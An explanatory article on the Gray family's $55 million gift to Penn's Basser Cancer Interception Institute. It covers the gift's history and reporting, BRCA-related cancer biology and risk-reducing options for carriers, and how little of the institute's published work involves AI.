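# The Basser Cancer Interception Institute: the Grays' $55 million gift and the use of AI against hereditary cancer

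## The gift, its date and the idea behind it

The Basser Cancer Interception Institute at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) works on inherited cancers. Its scientists look for ways to find and stop abnormal cells before they form a tumour that a doctor could diagnose. Jon and Mindy Gray, a married couple who both graduated from Penn in 1992, founded it with a $55 million gift to Penn's Basser Center for BRCA. Penn Medicine's announcement, *$55 million gift creates new Cancer Interception Institute* (2022), is dated September 15, 2022.

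Jon Gray is president and chief operating officer of the investment firm Blackstone, and was still president in November 2026, according to Reuters' *Blackstone president says more tech sector fundraising ahead* (2026). Mindy Gray chairs the Basser Center's leadership council and sits on the board of Penn Medicine, which runs the university's hospitals and medical school. The couple's Gray Foundation pays for cancer research at many universities and for programmes for low-income young people in New York. Its research grants are separate from the institute.

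Everyone has the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2, whose proteins help cells repair broken DNA. Some people inherit a harmful mutation in one of them, which raises their risk of breast, ovarian, prostate and pancreatic cancer. Doctors call these people carriers, whether or not they have had cancer. Each child of a carrier, male or female, has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation. The Gray Foundation's *BRCA Initiatives* estimates that about a million people in the United States carry such a mutation without knowing it.

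Mindy Gray's sister, Faith Basser, died of BRCA-related ovarian cancer at 44. In the Gray Foundation's *Who We Are*, the Grays say her death made BRCA research a priority for them. In 2012 they gave Penn $25 million to found a centre named after her. Penn Medicine planned to spend that first gift on an endowed professorship, new faculty, a research prize, and shared facilities for bioinformatics and for making DNA vaccines. The idea behind the institute dates from at least ten years before its founding. Chi Van Dang, who directed Penn's cancer centre at the time of the first gift and now advises the Gray Foundation on science, expected the new centre to help researchers "stop entire categories of cancers before they ever appear".

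### Why the gift looks like news from 2026

*Jon and Mindy Gray bet $55M on AI to catch cancer*, published by the technology news site The Next Web on June 30, 2026, presents the gift and the institute as new and gives no date for the donation. Its account of the institute's plans closely follows Penn's 2022 release, moving in the same order from drugs and "immune-based" therapies to "biomarkers and artificial intelligence". It puts the couple's giving to all causes at "well past $250 million". Penn had already reported over $250 million in 2022, and by August 2023 the total was above $375 million.

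The dated records all place the gift in 2022. The University of Pennsylvania's *Mindy and Jon Gray Gift Announcement* (2022), a page from the office of then-president Liz Magill, is dated September 14, one day before the public release. The student newspaper, The Daily Pennsylvanian, covered the donation in *Penn alumni donate $55 million to Basser Center for BRCA* on the day Penn announced it. In August 2023, the Gray Foundation dated the $55 million gift to the previous year. In 2026, Penn Today, the university's news service, described the institute as "established in 2022".

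Neither Penn nor the Gray Foundation appears to have announced a second $55 million gift, which would also explain the article, and the foundation's own totals are too low to include one. The Gray Foundation (2025) put the couple's giving to BRCA work since 2012 at over $200 million in guidelines for grant applicants that it updated in November 2025. The next large commitment came on June 30, 2026, the day of The Next Web's article, when the foundation announced $35 million over three years for 16 research teams. That brought the BRCA total to more than $235 million, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt Researchers Among Recipients of $35M for BRCA-Related Cancer Research*. A second $55 million gift would have brought it to about $290 million.

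The Grays did commit new money to BRCA research in the summer of 2026, but that gift was $35 million and went to separate research projects, three of them led from Harvard Medical School. The shared date may explain why the older gift was in the news again, though this is a guess, since The Next Web's article does not mention the $35 million.

The 2022 gift can also be confused with an earlier $55 million figure. In May 2017 the Grays gave the Basser Center $21 million, which raised their total pledges to the centre to $55 million, according to the Gray Foundation's *New $21 Million Gift Puts Basser Center for BRCA at the Forefront* (2017). That total had built up over five years, and the $55 million of 2022 was a single gift on top of it.

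### What the published totals count

According to Penn's 2022 release, the Grays had given over $125 million to Penn in the preceding decade and over $250 million to all causes. Penn Today's 2026 article gives a total of $115 million because it counts only support for the Basser Center. The difference between $115 million and $125 million matches a 2019 scholarship gift described in The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn receives $10 million to benefit first-generation, low-income students from NYC* (2019). That gift probably explains the difference, but Penn Medicine's *Philanthropy propels the next generation of research and care* credits the whole $125 million to Penn Medicine, which would leave no room for undergraduate scholarships.

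| As of | Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | $55 million | Pledges to the Basser Center | Gray Foundation |
| September 2022 | $115 million | Support for the Basser Center, including the institute | Penn Today |
| September 2022 | over $125 million | Commitments to Penn | Penn Medicine |
| September 2022 | over $250 million | All causes | Penn Medicine |
| August 2023 | $187 million | BRCA research at all institutions | Gray Foundation |
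| August 2023 | over $375 million | All causes | Gray Foundation |
| November 2025 | over $200 million | BRCA work at all institutions | Gray Foundation |
| November 2025 | over $550 million | All causes | Gray Foundation |
| June 2026 | over $235 million | BRCA work at all institutions | University of Pittsburgh |

Much of the recent growth in the total for all causes has little to do with Penn. In May 2025 the Gray Foundation announced $125 million for Tel Aviv University's medical faculty, mostly to train more doctors but partly for BRCA research. The foundation's *Advancing BRCA Science* now puts the total for all causes at $600 million.

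### What interception means

Before a cancerous tumour forms, cells pick up abnormalities and may form a precancer, a patch of abnormal cells that can become cancer but often does not. Interception means finding and stopping these abnormal cells before they form a tumour that doctors can diagnose.

Interception sits between two older ideas, prevention and treatment. Prevention happens before anything has gone wrong, as when a surgeon removes a carrier's healthy ovaries or a nurse vaccinates a teenager against HPV, the virus behind most cervical cancer. Treatment begins once there is a cancer. Weir (2023), in *Can we intercept cancer?*, pictured the course of the disease as a line on a chalkboard, with a healthy cell at the left end and advanced cancer at the right. Robert Vonderheide, who directs Penn's Abramson Cancer Center, told Weir that the field had spent "a lot of time looking to the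 right" and now had the chance to look left. Clinical Research News' *Vaccine ‘Intercepts’ Pancreatic Cancer in High-Risk Populations* (2026) likewise classes HPV vaccination as prevention and defines interception as treating the precancer. It adds that a precancer in the pancreas generally takes about a decade to turn into cancer, so there might be time to act.

Colonoscopy is the familiar example. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel, looks for polyps that can grow into colorectal cancer, and removes them on the spot, and new ones take years to grow. Vonderheide hopes that drugs and vaccines could also be used intermittently. A patient would take one for a few weeks or months to clear out the abnormal cells and might then need nothing more for several years. A short course also means less exposure to the drug and fewer side effects, which is important when the patient is not ill.

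Penn's researchers have begun with people at high inherited risk. Susan Domchek, the oncologist who directs the Basser Center, told Weir they chose BRCA carriers because scientists already know their cancer risk fairly well and because carriers badly want something better than surgery. "We want to offer better options than removing body parts," Domchek said.

Polyps are easier to intercept because a doctor can find one with a camera and remove it minutes later. Ovarian and pancreatic cancer had no reliable method of early detection when Penn announced the gift, as its release acknowledged. The release also uses "interception" more loosely than the definition above. It includes stopping the first abnormal cells and also keeping cancer from developing in the first place, which most people would call prevention.

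### The plan for one carrier's lifetime

To show how interception might work, Penn Medicine described the future care of a hypothetical 25-year-old woman who learns she has a BRCA mutation.

At 25 she begins close monitoring, for example with liquid biopsies, which test blood or another body fluid for traces of cancer. At 40, as her risk climbs, her doctors give her a cancer vaccine to stop precancerous cells from growing and delay cancer. At 55 she might take a PARP inhibitor, a drug that blocks one of the cell's other ways of repairing DNA. At 70 she has one more intervention, perhaps preventive radiation or immunotherapy, which works through the immune system.

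Penn Medicine described these steps as possible future care, saying a plan "could potentially include" them. Some were closer to practice than others.

In 2022, doctors already offered monitoring to carriers who did not have surgery, but a blood test good enough to detect abnormal cells developing into cancer was still hypothetical. In February 2023, two Penn researchers, Erica Carpenter and Bryson Katona, were still refining a blood test for pancreatic cancer before trying it in the clinic. They were aiming to detect early cancer, which is easier to find than precancer.

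Weir reported that Domchek had first given the vaccine to patients in remission, to keep their cancer from returning, and by early 2023 was testing it in carriers who had never had cancer. The hope that it would stop precancers in these carriers was still unproven.

PARP inhibitors were the most established item on the list. Regulators had already approved them for treating BRCA-related cancers and for preventing relapse. But side effects that someone with cancer will accept may be too much for a woman of 55 who has never had it. Penn Medicine described the step at 70 in a single sentence and named no trial of either option.

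The plan also differs from colonoscopy, in which a doctor removes a polyp that is already there, because it doesn't require a doctor to find a precancer first. In Penn's example, the woman receives the vaccine at 40 because of her age and her mutation. If care worked that way, doctors would be treating some carriers who had no precancer and others whose precancer would never have progressed. The Cancer Research Institute, a charity that funds immunotherapy research, explains in *Before Cancer Takes Hold* that because many of the people treated might never develop cancer, an intervention has to lower their future risk without damaging their current health. It adds that it is hard to tell whether such an intervention has worked. An immune response to a vaccine does not prove that it prevented anything, and without reliable short-term markers researchers would have to follow thousands of participants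 for years.

### What Penn promised on AI

Most of the programme Penn announced in 2022 was conventional laboratory and clinical research. The team would study samples from the Basser Center's tissue bank and data from a precancer atlas that the Gray Foundation supports to identify the earliest changes in BRCA-related cancers. It would also look for ways to interrupt the growth of abnormal cells. The gift would pay for a unit to run prevention trials, including "window of opportunity" trials, in which women who have already decided on a preventive mastectomy take a drug beforehand so that researchers can test its safety.

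Penn Medicine mentions artificial intelligence twice in the release, each time as part of a longer list. It first refers to "new methods of detecting cancer cells with biomarkers and artificial intelligence". A biomarker is a measurable sign of what is happening in the body, such as a protein or a fragment of DNA in the blood. The release later refers to "new early detection strategies employing AI and new forms of imaging". Penn Medicine did not name a project, dataset, researcher or sum of money in connection with either phrase.

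The Next Web made much more of this. Its headline describes the Grays as betting the full $55 million on AI, and its article places AI "close to the centre" of the institute's methods. Nothing in the 2022 release supports so large a claim. The article does give a sensible account of why AI might help. The AI in question is machine learning, in which a program learns from examples to tell one kind of case from another. Early cancer may leave only faint traces, scattered across blood, tissue and molecular data, and a program that has studied many cases might recognise a combination that a person would overlook. Carpenter and Katona's blood test works this way, using an algorithm to look for patterns across several markers of pancreatic cancer at once. Weir's article does not connect that test with the Grays' money.

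AI has a much more clearly defined role in the foundation's separate grants of June 2026. *Azizi and McFaline-Figueroa Labs Earn Prestigious Gray Foundation Award* (Hadley, 2026) describes one of these grants, worth up to $500,000 over two years. Elham Azizi, a biomedical engineer at Columbia University, will use it to build AI models of how abnormal cells, immune cells and the surrounding tissue interact before a tumour appears. The models will use data from the precancer atlas.

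## How BRCA mutations lead to cancer, and what carriers can do now

The abnormal cells that interception targets start with a failure to repair DNA. A break through both strands of DNA is among the most dangerous kinds of damage a cell can suffer. Cells can repair such a break by homologous recombination, which copies the missing stretch from an intact version of the same sequence and makes almost no mistakes. They can also rejoin the loose ends, a quick process called end joining that often loses a few letters of the sequence.

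*Unraveling Homologous Recombination Deficiency in Ovarian Cancer* (2025) describes the steps of the copying method. It works mainly after a cell duplicates its DNA and before it divides, when the cell has a spare copy of the chromosome to work from. Enzymes, with help from the BRCA1 protein, trim back one strand on each side of the break, leaving single-stranded tails. The BRCA2 protein then helps coat the tails with another protein, RAD51. A coated tail finds the matching sequence on the spare copy and pairs with it, and the cell fills the gap from that template. BRCA1 also has other roles, including helping to pause cell division when DNA is damaged, according to *Examining the connection between BRCA1/2 mutations and uterine cancer* (2026).

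Everyone inherits two copies of each gene, one from each parent. A carrier has one harmful copy and one working copy, and the working copy normally makes enough protein to repair DNA accurately. People who inherit two harmful copies can have Fanconi anaemia, a severe illness in which the bone marrow fails. In a carrier, errors start to build up when a single cell loses its working copy by chance, because that cell and its descendants then rely mostly on end joining. Most errors are harmless, but some fall in genes that control growth. The lack of accurate repair also makes these cells vulnerable to PARP inhibitors.

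This account may be slightly too simple. *Gastric epithelium from BRCA1 and BRCA2 carriers harbors increased double-stranded DNA damage* (2025) reports more DNA breaks in the stomach lining of carriers, so one working copy of the gene may not always be enough. The account also doesn't explain why carriers' cancers tend to occur in the breast, ovary, pancreas and prostate, even though cells in every organ have to repair broken DNA.

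### From the fallopian tube to the ovary

Most ovarian cancers are high-grade serous carcinomas, a fast-spreading type, and researchers now think most of these start in the fallopian tube. *Serous tubal intraepithelial carcinoma* (Shih, Wang and Vang, 2025) describes a sequence of changes that turns normal-looking cells in the tube into a cancer that spreads to the ovary and beyond.

The earliest visible sign is a "p53 signature", a small row of cells with a mutation in TP53. This gene makes p53, a protein that normally stops damaged cells from multiplying. The cells look healthy under a microscope and hardly divide, so a pathologist needs a special stain to find them. They can appear in several places in both tubes and stay there without getting worse. *Ovarian Precancerous Lesions and Their Molecular Landscape* (2026) points out that healthy BRCA carriers have p53 signatures too, which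 means a TP53 mutation alone is not enough to cause cancer.

With further mutations, some of these cells form a serous tubal intraepithelial carcinoma, or STIC. The cells in a STIC are misshapen, piled on top of each other and dividing faster than nearby cells, but they have not yet invaded the tissue underneath. Many have extra copies of CCNE1, a gene that drives cell division.

A STIC takes about six and a half years on average to become ovarian cancer, according to two studies cited in *Human peritoneal fluid exerts ovulation- and nonovulation-sourced oncogenic activities*. The studies sequenced DNA and used mathematical models to work backwards. Nobody has watched the change happen, because pathologists find STICs in tubes that surgeons have already removed. It is also unclear whether a STIC found by chance in a woman without cancer is dangerous. *Reconstruction of epithelial transcriptional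 trajectories reveals heterogeneous progression and early therapy-resistance programs* (2026) raises the possibility that some of these isolated lesions are dormant. If many are, the average would be a poor guide for the women who have them.

High-grade serous cancer spreads quickly once it forms. Doctors find over 70% of cases at stage III or IV, and only 20–40% of patients with advanced disease survive five years, according to *Serous Tubal Intraepithelial Carcinoma (STIC)* (2024). Acting in the years before the cancer forms is therefore much better than acting in the months after.

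### Common lesions in the pancreas

Pancreatic intraepithelial neoplasia, or PanIN, is a patch of abnormal cells in the small ducts of the pancreas. Pedro and Wood (2025) estimate in *Early neoplastic lesions of the pancreas* that about 85% of cases of the most common type of pancreatic cancer arise from PanINs. Nearly all PanINs have a mutation in KRAS, a gene that controls cell growth and that drug companies are now targeting.

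PanINs are very common. Researchers found an average of 13 per cubic centimetre in 46 slabs of normal pancreas. Most are low-grade, meaning their cells are only mildly abnormal, and the vast majority of these never become cancer. High-grade PanINs, whose cells have usually also lost the protective genes CDKN2A or TP53, are found in fewer than 5% of pancreases without cancer. People at high inherited risk have more lesions of both grades. In one study, they had over 17 times as many PanINs as other people of the same age.

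Estimates of how often a PanIN becomes cancer differ widely. *Aspects and outcomes of surveillance for individuals at high-risk of pancreatic cancer* gives a lifetime risk of 1.3–1.5% for the mildest grade, 5–6% for the next and 28–33% for the most severe. *GATA4 loss promotes mutant Kras-driven pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* (2026) cites an estimate that one adult pancreas may contain up to about 1,000 PanINs, each with a risk of around one in a million.

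These figures probably measure different things. If each lesion had a 1.3% chance of becoming cancer, a person with 1,000 lesions would develop 13 cancers on average. The percentages make more sense as risks per person. Most adults have PanINs, and BC Cancer, British Columbia's public cancer agency, puts the general population's risk of pancreatic cancer at 1.3%.

The *GATA4* paper also argues that there is no direct evidence, in mice or people, that pancreatic cancer arises from PanINs. A KRAS mutation might instead lead to either a PanIN or cancer, depending on the state of the cell. Most specialists accept that PanINs can become cancer, but if they are wrong, eliminating low-grade PanINs would do little to prevent it.

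Pedro and Wood cite models in which the PanINs that progress take roughly 4 to 12 years to become cancer. Doctors currently have little chance to use that time because PanINs are essentially invisible on scans. Researchers found some of the larger ones by reviewing old CT images, but many of those may have been too big to count as PanINs under the usual definition.

### What is known about the breast and prostate

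Ductal carcinoma in situ is a familiar early breast lesion in which abnormal cells fill a milk duct but have not broken out of it. Doctors usually treat it as an early cancer. *Genetic Testing for Hereditary Cancers* (2025), a patient guide from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres, includes it under breast cancer.

Much less is known about what comes before that in carriers. In early work for a breast atlas, Katherine Nathanson of Penn and colleagues at Harvard found a group of cells that accumulates with age and seems to show early genetic changes, as Weir reported in 2023. They had not yet worked out how a BRCA mutation affects those cells. Researchers at MD Anderson Cancer Center have found abnormal RNA, made from parts of different genes, in both breast tumours and at-risk breast tissue, according to the National Cancer Institute's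 *Chimeric RNA driven neopeptide vaccine for prevention of breast cancer* (2025). Neither finding shows how long a first lesion takes to become a tumour.

The prostate also has a recognised early lesion, high-grade prostatic intraepithelial neoplasia, but there seems to be no agreed account of how a BRCA2 mutation leads from that lesion to cancer, or how long it takes. An interception trial in either organ would have a less certain target than one aimed at STICs.

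### How high the risks are

The risks depend heavily on which gene has the mutation. The BRCA1 and general-population figures below come from BC Cancer. The BRCA2 figures are NCCN's ranges, as given in the *Gene table* published by Natera, a genetic-testing company.

| Cancer | BRCA1 carriers, to age 80 | BRCA2 carriers, lifetime | General population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, women | 72% | 55–69% | 12.5% |
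| Ovarian | 48.3% | 13–29% | 1–2% |
| Pancreatic | under 5% | 5–10% | 1.3% |
| Prostate | 7–26% | 19–61% | 12.5% |
| Breast, men | 1.2% | 1.8–7.1% | under 1% |

*Estimands for Clinical Effectiveness of Risk-Reducing Early Salpingectomy* (Sia, Lane and colleagues, 2025) uses similar estimates of ovarian cancer risk, 44% for BRCA1 and 17% for BRCA2. For prostate cancer, the BRCA1 range includes the average man's risk of 12.5%, so the evidence for a raised risk is much stronger for BRCA2.

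A carrier's risk can be well above or below average. Katie O'Brien of the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences and colleagues pooled 13 American studies covering 67,692 women, half of whom had had breast cancer. They found the risk from a given mutation varied with family history and with factors that women may be able to change, according to HealthDay's *Estimates of breast ca risk for pathogenic variants vary by family hx* (2025).

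That could change the advice a woman receives. Fahima Dossa, a surgical oncologist at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, led a 2026 study of people who had taken BRCA tests. In Powers Health's *Family history plays role in genetic risk for breast cancer researchers find* (2026), she suggests that a doctor might recommend more frequent scans to a carrier in her 50s or 60s with no family history of breast cancer, and bring up mastectomy with a young carrier who has several affected relatives.

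The mutation's type and position matter too, at least in BRCA2. *Association of Gene Variant Type and Location with Breast Cancer Risk* (Akamandisa, Boddicker and colleagues, 2025) compared 32,247 women who had breast cancer with 32,544 of similar age who did not. Nathanson and Susan Domchek of the Basser Center were part of the team. A gene's code is divided into numbered blocks called exons, and truncating mutations cut the protein short. Truncating mutations in exon 11 of BRCA2 raised breast cancer risk less than those elsewhere in the gene. The odds ratio, which measures how strongly a mutation is associated with the disease, was 13.5 for exons 1–10 (95% confidence interval 6.0–38.7) and 9.0 for exons 13–27 (4.9–18.5).

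Women with mutations in exons 13–27 were also 5.5 years younger at diagnosis than those with exon 11 mutations. But cancers in women with exon 11 mutations more often lacked the oestrogen receptor, and hormone-blocking drugs do not work on such tumours. The researchers found no similar effect of a mutation's position in BRCA1.

Some BRCA2 mutations leave the protein partly working. *Breast Cancer Screening and Genetic Testing* (Pal, 2026), a set of slides for an NCCN congress, gives carriers of these mutations a lifetime risk of about 24% for breast cancer and 4% for ovarian cancer. A breast cancer risk of 24% would normally lead to MRI screening rather than preventive mastectomy, which doctors generally discuss only above 40%. But the slides also include a family with one of these supposedly milder mutations whose history did not look mild. Doctors aren't yet ready to base a carrier's care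 on the exact mutation alone.

### Screening the breasts or removing them

The CDC's *Strategies for Managing Risk* reports that NCCN recommends a mammogram and a breast MRI every year, starting between ages 25 and 40 depending on the mutation and family history. MRI screening should usually continue until age 75, according to DenseBreast-info's *What is the screening management for various other mutation carriers*. These scans can catch a tumour while it is small, but they cannot prevent one.

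Removing both breasts lowers the risk of breast cancer. In *Managing Risk for Hereditary Breast, Ovarian, and Related Cancers*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention calls surgery the most effective way for carriers to prevent breast and ovarian cancer. NCCN recommends removing the ovaries and fallopian tubes but presents mastectomy as an option to consider, probably because doctors can screen the breasts fairly well.

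Drugs are another option for women at high risk. Before menopause, a woman can take tamoxifen, usually for five years, to reduce oestrogen's effect on the breast. After menopause, she can take raloxifene, which also blocks oestrogen, or an aromatase inhibitor, which lowers the body's supply of it.

Men who carry a mutation have fewer choices. A doctor should examine their breasts every year from age 35, according to FORCE, an American organisation for people with inherited cancer risk. Men can also be screened for prostate cancer with a blood test for PSA, a protein the prostate makes.

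### Removing the ovaries and tubes

For women, the most important operation is the removal of both ovaries and both fallopian tubes. According to FORCE's summary, the latest NCCN guideline puts the age for this surgery at 35–40 for women with a BRCA1 mutation and 40–45 for those with a BRCA2 mutation.

The operation reduces risk by 96%, according to Gootzen, Hermens and colleagues in *Menopause-related quality of life 5 years after salpingectomy with delayed oophorectomy* (2026). *Opportunistic salpingectomy for ovarian cancer prevention* (2026) gives a lower estimate of 70–85%. In a study of more than 2,500 carriers who had the surgery, 1.5% of those with BRCA1 mutations and 0.2% of those with BRCA2 mutations developed high-grade serous cancer within 20 years, according to *Bilateral Salpingo-Oophorectomy Is Superior to Salpingectomy Alone in Preventing Non-Tubal Tumor Development* (2025).

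Removing the ovaries of a woman who has not reached menopause causes early menopause. Her oestrogen levels drop suddenly, which can cause hot flushes, poor sleep, low mood and sexual problems. In the longer term, the loss of oestrogen raises the risk of heart disease and osteoporosis, and possibly of cognitive decline. Carriers who have never had breast cancer can usually take hormone therapy, which helps, but Sia and colleagues note that it does not fully relieve hot flushes or sexual problems. They also report that about 10% of women who have the operation before menopause regret it, compared with 1% of those who have it afterwards.

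*From Fallopian Tube to Ovarian Cancer* (2025) cites an analysis in which 30% to 70% of high-risk women postponed the surgery.

### Taking out the tubes first

If most of these cancers start in the tubes, a surgeon could remove the tubes once a woman has finished having children and leave the ovaries until later. She would avoid early menopause and might get some protection sooner. But she would need two operations, and nobody yet knows how much cancer the first one prevents.

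The longest follow-up on quality of life comes from the Dutch TUBA study, in which Gootzen and colleagues followed 570 carriers after surgery. The women chose their own operation, and 410 (72%) chose to have only their tubes removed at first. After five years, menopausal symptoms, scored from 0 to 63, did not clearly differ between the groups, partly because 72 of the women who had first had only their tubes removed had since had their ovaries removed too.

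Symptoms had worsened less among the women who still had their ovaries, by 2.4 points compared with women who had their ovaries removed and took no hormones (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 4.8), and by 1.9 points compared with those who took hormones (0.1 to 3.7). These gains are modest, since natural menopause adds about 5 points. The groups also differed from the start. Of the 50 women who took no hormones after their ovaries were removed, 21 had already had breast cancer, compared with 60 of the 410 who had their tubes removed first.

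By July 2025, none of the women whose tissue had looked normal at their first operation had developed ovarian cancer. This is encouraging, but the study was too small to show that the approach is safe.

Three other studies are designed to settle that question. All of them let women choose their surgery, because patients and doctors would not accept random assignment. TUBA-WISP-II, in the United States and the Netherlands, is planned to include 3,000 women. SOROCk, an American study, is following BRCA1 carriers for 20 years. The British PROTECTOR study recruited 1,250 women between 2019 and 2024, and its researchers now want to extend it.

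Sia and colleagues, who work on PROTECTOR, explain why a firm answer is so hard to get. They propose to measure the proportion of cancers that removing the tubes prevents:

R = 1 − (pₛ / pₑ)

Here pₛ is the share of women who develop ovarian cancer after the operation, and pₑ is the share expected to develop it without the operation. Among 1,150 women followed for eight years, the researchers would expect about 35 cancers without surgery. They assume that removing the tubes prevents 65% of these, which would leave about 12. A difference that large would be enough to show that the operation prevents at least 20% of cancers.

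It would not show that removing only the tubes works nearly as well as removing both the tubes and the ovaries. The team calculated that a strict test of that would take 19,200 women and 12 years. TUBA-WISP-II compares the two operations, but Sia and colleagues object that it counts cancers that pathologists find in the tissue on the day of surgery. Those cancers should be equally common in both groups and could hide a real difference that emerges later.

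The 65% figure is an informed guess, based partly on studies of women at ordinary risk and partly on evidence that about 70% of the hidden cancers found during carriers' preventive surgery are in the fallopian tubes. In mice, removing only the tubes protected less than removing the ovaries as well. NCCN does not currently consider removing the tubes first to be standard care for carriers, and *Screening and prevention of ovarian cancer* (2024) advises surgeons to offer it only within research.

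### What doctors still cannot detect

The pancreas has no equivalent preventive operation, so carriers at higher risk have regular scans. NCCN suggests that people with a BRCA2 mutation consider yearly screening from age 50, or from ten years before the youngest age at which a relative was diagnosed with pancreatic cancer, if that is sooner. It suggests the same for people with a BRCA1 mutation only if a close relative has had the disease. Doctors use an MRI of the pancreas and its ducts, or an ultrasound probe passed down the throat.

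Studies suggest that this surveillance helps high-risk people live longer, but it mostly finds tumours and cysts, and misses PanINs. Finding a tumour early also helps less than it does with breast cancer. Pancreatic cancer spreads so early that only 44% of patients survive five years even when doctors find it before any visible spread. Scans can also lead to serious surgery for something harmless.

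No effective screening exists for ovarian cancer, despite large trials. NCCN says doctors should offer blood tests that look for tumour DNA to people at high inherited risk only within clinical trials, because nobody has established how many early cancers the tests miss or how many false alarms they cause.

A woman with a BRCA1 mutation may therefore have to decide whether to have her ovaries removed at 35 before she can know if there is a STIC in her fallopian tubes. At present, a STIC can be found only after the operation, when a pathologist examines the tissue.

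## What the institute has funded, and how much of it uses AI

Penn has published an amount for only one of the institute's projects, a five-year, $5 million programme to develop vaccines against precancers. That is about 9% of the $55 million gift. Penn has named the lead researchers of three other projects but hasn't said what those projects cost. AI doesn't seem to be central to any of the four, although Penn has said very little about three of them.

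### The projects Penn has named

The vaccine programme, the Basser Immune-Interception Initiative, aims to train the immune system to attack tumours at their earliest stages. Christopher Hunter of Penn's veterinary school directs it, according to the Basser Center for BRCA's *University of Pennsylvania Researchers Launch New Interception Initiative*. The team includes Robert Vonderheide and Drew Weissman, whose mRNA work led to Covid-19 vaccines and a Nobel Prize. An earlier version of the notice, the Basser Center for BRCA's *Penn Medicine Researchers Launch New Interception Initiative*, was online by August 2025, so the money should last until about 2030.

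The institute's web page, Basser Center for BRCA's *Halting Cancer in Its Tracks*, lists the other three projects. Lewis Chodosh leads one, Bryson Katona and Sydney Shaffer lead another, and Gregory Bowman leads the third. The page doesn't give the projects' titles or funding amounts. It was unfinished in February 2026, when its text still included an editor's request for an "approved update for clinical trial". Penn may well have the missing details but not have posted them.

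The Basser Center for BRCA's regular research grants offer some clues. Chodosh has had a grant for "Secondary Interception of Breast Cancer Recurrence in BRCA Carriers", which suggests work with people who have already had cancer. Bowman has had one for "Using Protein Dynamics to Understand and Treat BRCA1-Mediated Cancers". Shaffer has had two for lineage tracing, which means working out which cells descend from which. One is on stomach cancer in carriers and the other is on their breast tissue before cancer develops. The stomach project seems the more likely match for a collaboration with Katona, who studies cancers of the digestive system.

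But these are guesses. The institute might be paying for the same projects, for later stages of them or for something else.

The centre's regular grants give a rough idea of scale. In 2026 it offered Penn faculty up to $200,000 a year for two years. If the institute's three awards were each that large, they would cost $1.2 million and bring the known total to $6.2 million, or 11% of the gift.

The institute probably also funds work it has not listed. According to Penn Medicine's 2026 article *New frontiers in nipping cancer in the bud*, the institute funds research on breast, prostate and ovarian cancer, but none of the titles above refers specifically to the prostate or the ovary.

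The institute's page also includes Susan Domchek's trial of a cancer vaccine in carriers, but not under the heading for projects it funds. The Gray Foundation lists the launch of a vaccine trial in carriers among the milestones it has reached with its partners. The trial is part of Penn's interception work, but the $55 million may not be funding it.

### What the tax filings add

The Gray Foundation's tax filings show money going to Penn for the institute, but not how Penn spends it. In 2025 the foundation paid Penn $13.1 million, about a fifth of its giving that year, according to Grantable's *Gray Foundation*, a profile built from the filings. The stated purposes were "project support", an atlas programme, the "basser interception center" and "general support", without the amount for each.

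Granted AI, which also compiles tax data, lists a $9.5 million payment to Penn for the "Basser Interception Center" alone. The payment was probably made in 2023, because the profile's other totals match the foundation's filing for that year. Cause IQ lists the same payment but gives the recipient as a Penn trust for retirees' medical benefits, which looks like a name-matching error.

At $9.5 million a year, the Grays would take almost six years to pay the full $55 million. If they are paying in instalments of roughly that size, Penn did not have the whole gift to spend in 2022 and may not have all of it yet.

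The foundation funds the institute and also makes its own research grants, so a payment from the foundation to a Penn scientist could be part of either.

Penn doesn't appear to have published a budget for the institute, so roughly $49 million of the gift has no public account. That money may still be in use, because universities often put part of a large gift into an endowment and spend a lot on salaries, equipment and support staff, which wouldn't appear in a list of research projects.

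### The other promises of 2022

In 2022 Penn Medicine said the gift would support a unit for prevention trials. Penn does not seem to have announced the unit's opening or publicised a "window of opportunity" trial under the institute's name. It has experience running a prevention trial, since the Basser Center finished enrolling people in a cancer vaccine trial in 2025. Domchek also expects the centre to find high-risk volunteers for trials of any vaccine that comes out of the new initiative. Penn may therefore already have the staff and skills the unit would need.

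Penn also promised new forms of imaging. The closest match among the Basser Center's recent grants funded Christine Edmonds's pilot study of hyperpolarised carbon-13 imaging, a type of MRI that follows how tissue uses a specially prepared carbon compound. Edmonds wanted to see whether it could improve early diagnosis of breast cancer in BRCA1 carriers. The grant has ended, and nothing connects it with the $55 million.

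The centre was paying for imaging research long before the institute existed. Basser Center for BRCA's *Past Internal Grants Awardees* includes projects on an advanced form of 3D mammography, imaging biomarkers for carriers and scans of tumour blood vessels. They come just after a grant marked 2014 in a list that seems to run from newest to oldest, so they probably date from 2014 or earlier. A new imaging grant at the centre would therefore not, on its own, show that the institute was keeping its promise.

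The third promise was early detection using AI. The Basser Center lists 45 current and recent grants, two of which mention AI or deep learning in their titles.

Yoseph Barash of Penn has one of the two grants, for using AI to study changes in the parts of the BRCA genes that do not code for protein. Doctors often can't tell whether such a change is harmful. Better answers would help establish who is a carrier, which is valuable but different from finding abnormal cells. Michiel Simons of Radboud University in the Netherlands had the other, for adding a deep learning model to how pathologists assess STICs and cancers of the fallopian tube. That is closer to early detection, though the assessment would still come after surgery. The Basser Center does not identify either grant as the institute's.

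Titles probably understate how much machine learning these researchers use, so two out of 45 is better read as a minimum. Maayan Levy's "Vaginal Metabolome-Based Prediction of Ovarian Cancer", for example, involves predicting cancer from many small molecules at once, and a researcher could easily use machine learning for that without mentioning it in the title.

### The Gray Foundation's own research grants

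The clearest example of AI-based detection at Penn is a project that the Gray Foundation funds separately from the $55 million gift. Moti Freiman of the Technion in Israel leads it, working with Karthik Sundaram and Dylan Tisdall at Penn and a team at the University of Chicago. They are developing an MRI scan that looks for raised iron levels in the fallopian tubes, a possible early sign of ovarian cancer. Freiman's group will use AI to search the images for signs that are hard to see by eye. The money comes from the foundation's $35 million round, according to ynet Global's *Israeli-led team wins grant to develop AI MRI for early ovarian cancer* (2026).

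That round was the third in the Gray Foundation's Team Science programme. In July 2019 the foundation gave $25 million to seven teams chosen from over 50 applications, after holding a symposium where BRCA experts debated which topics to fund. In August 2023 it gave another $25 million to seven teams, chosen from more than 55 applications. The 16 teams that shared the $35 million in 2026 were chosen from more than 85 applications, according to the University of Pittsburgh. The average award fell from about $3.6 million in the first two rounds to about $2.2 million in the third.

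These three rounds total $85 million, but the Gray Foundation says it has supported team science with over $100 million. It must have funded other team projects too.

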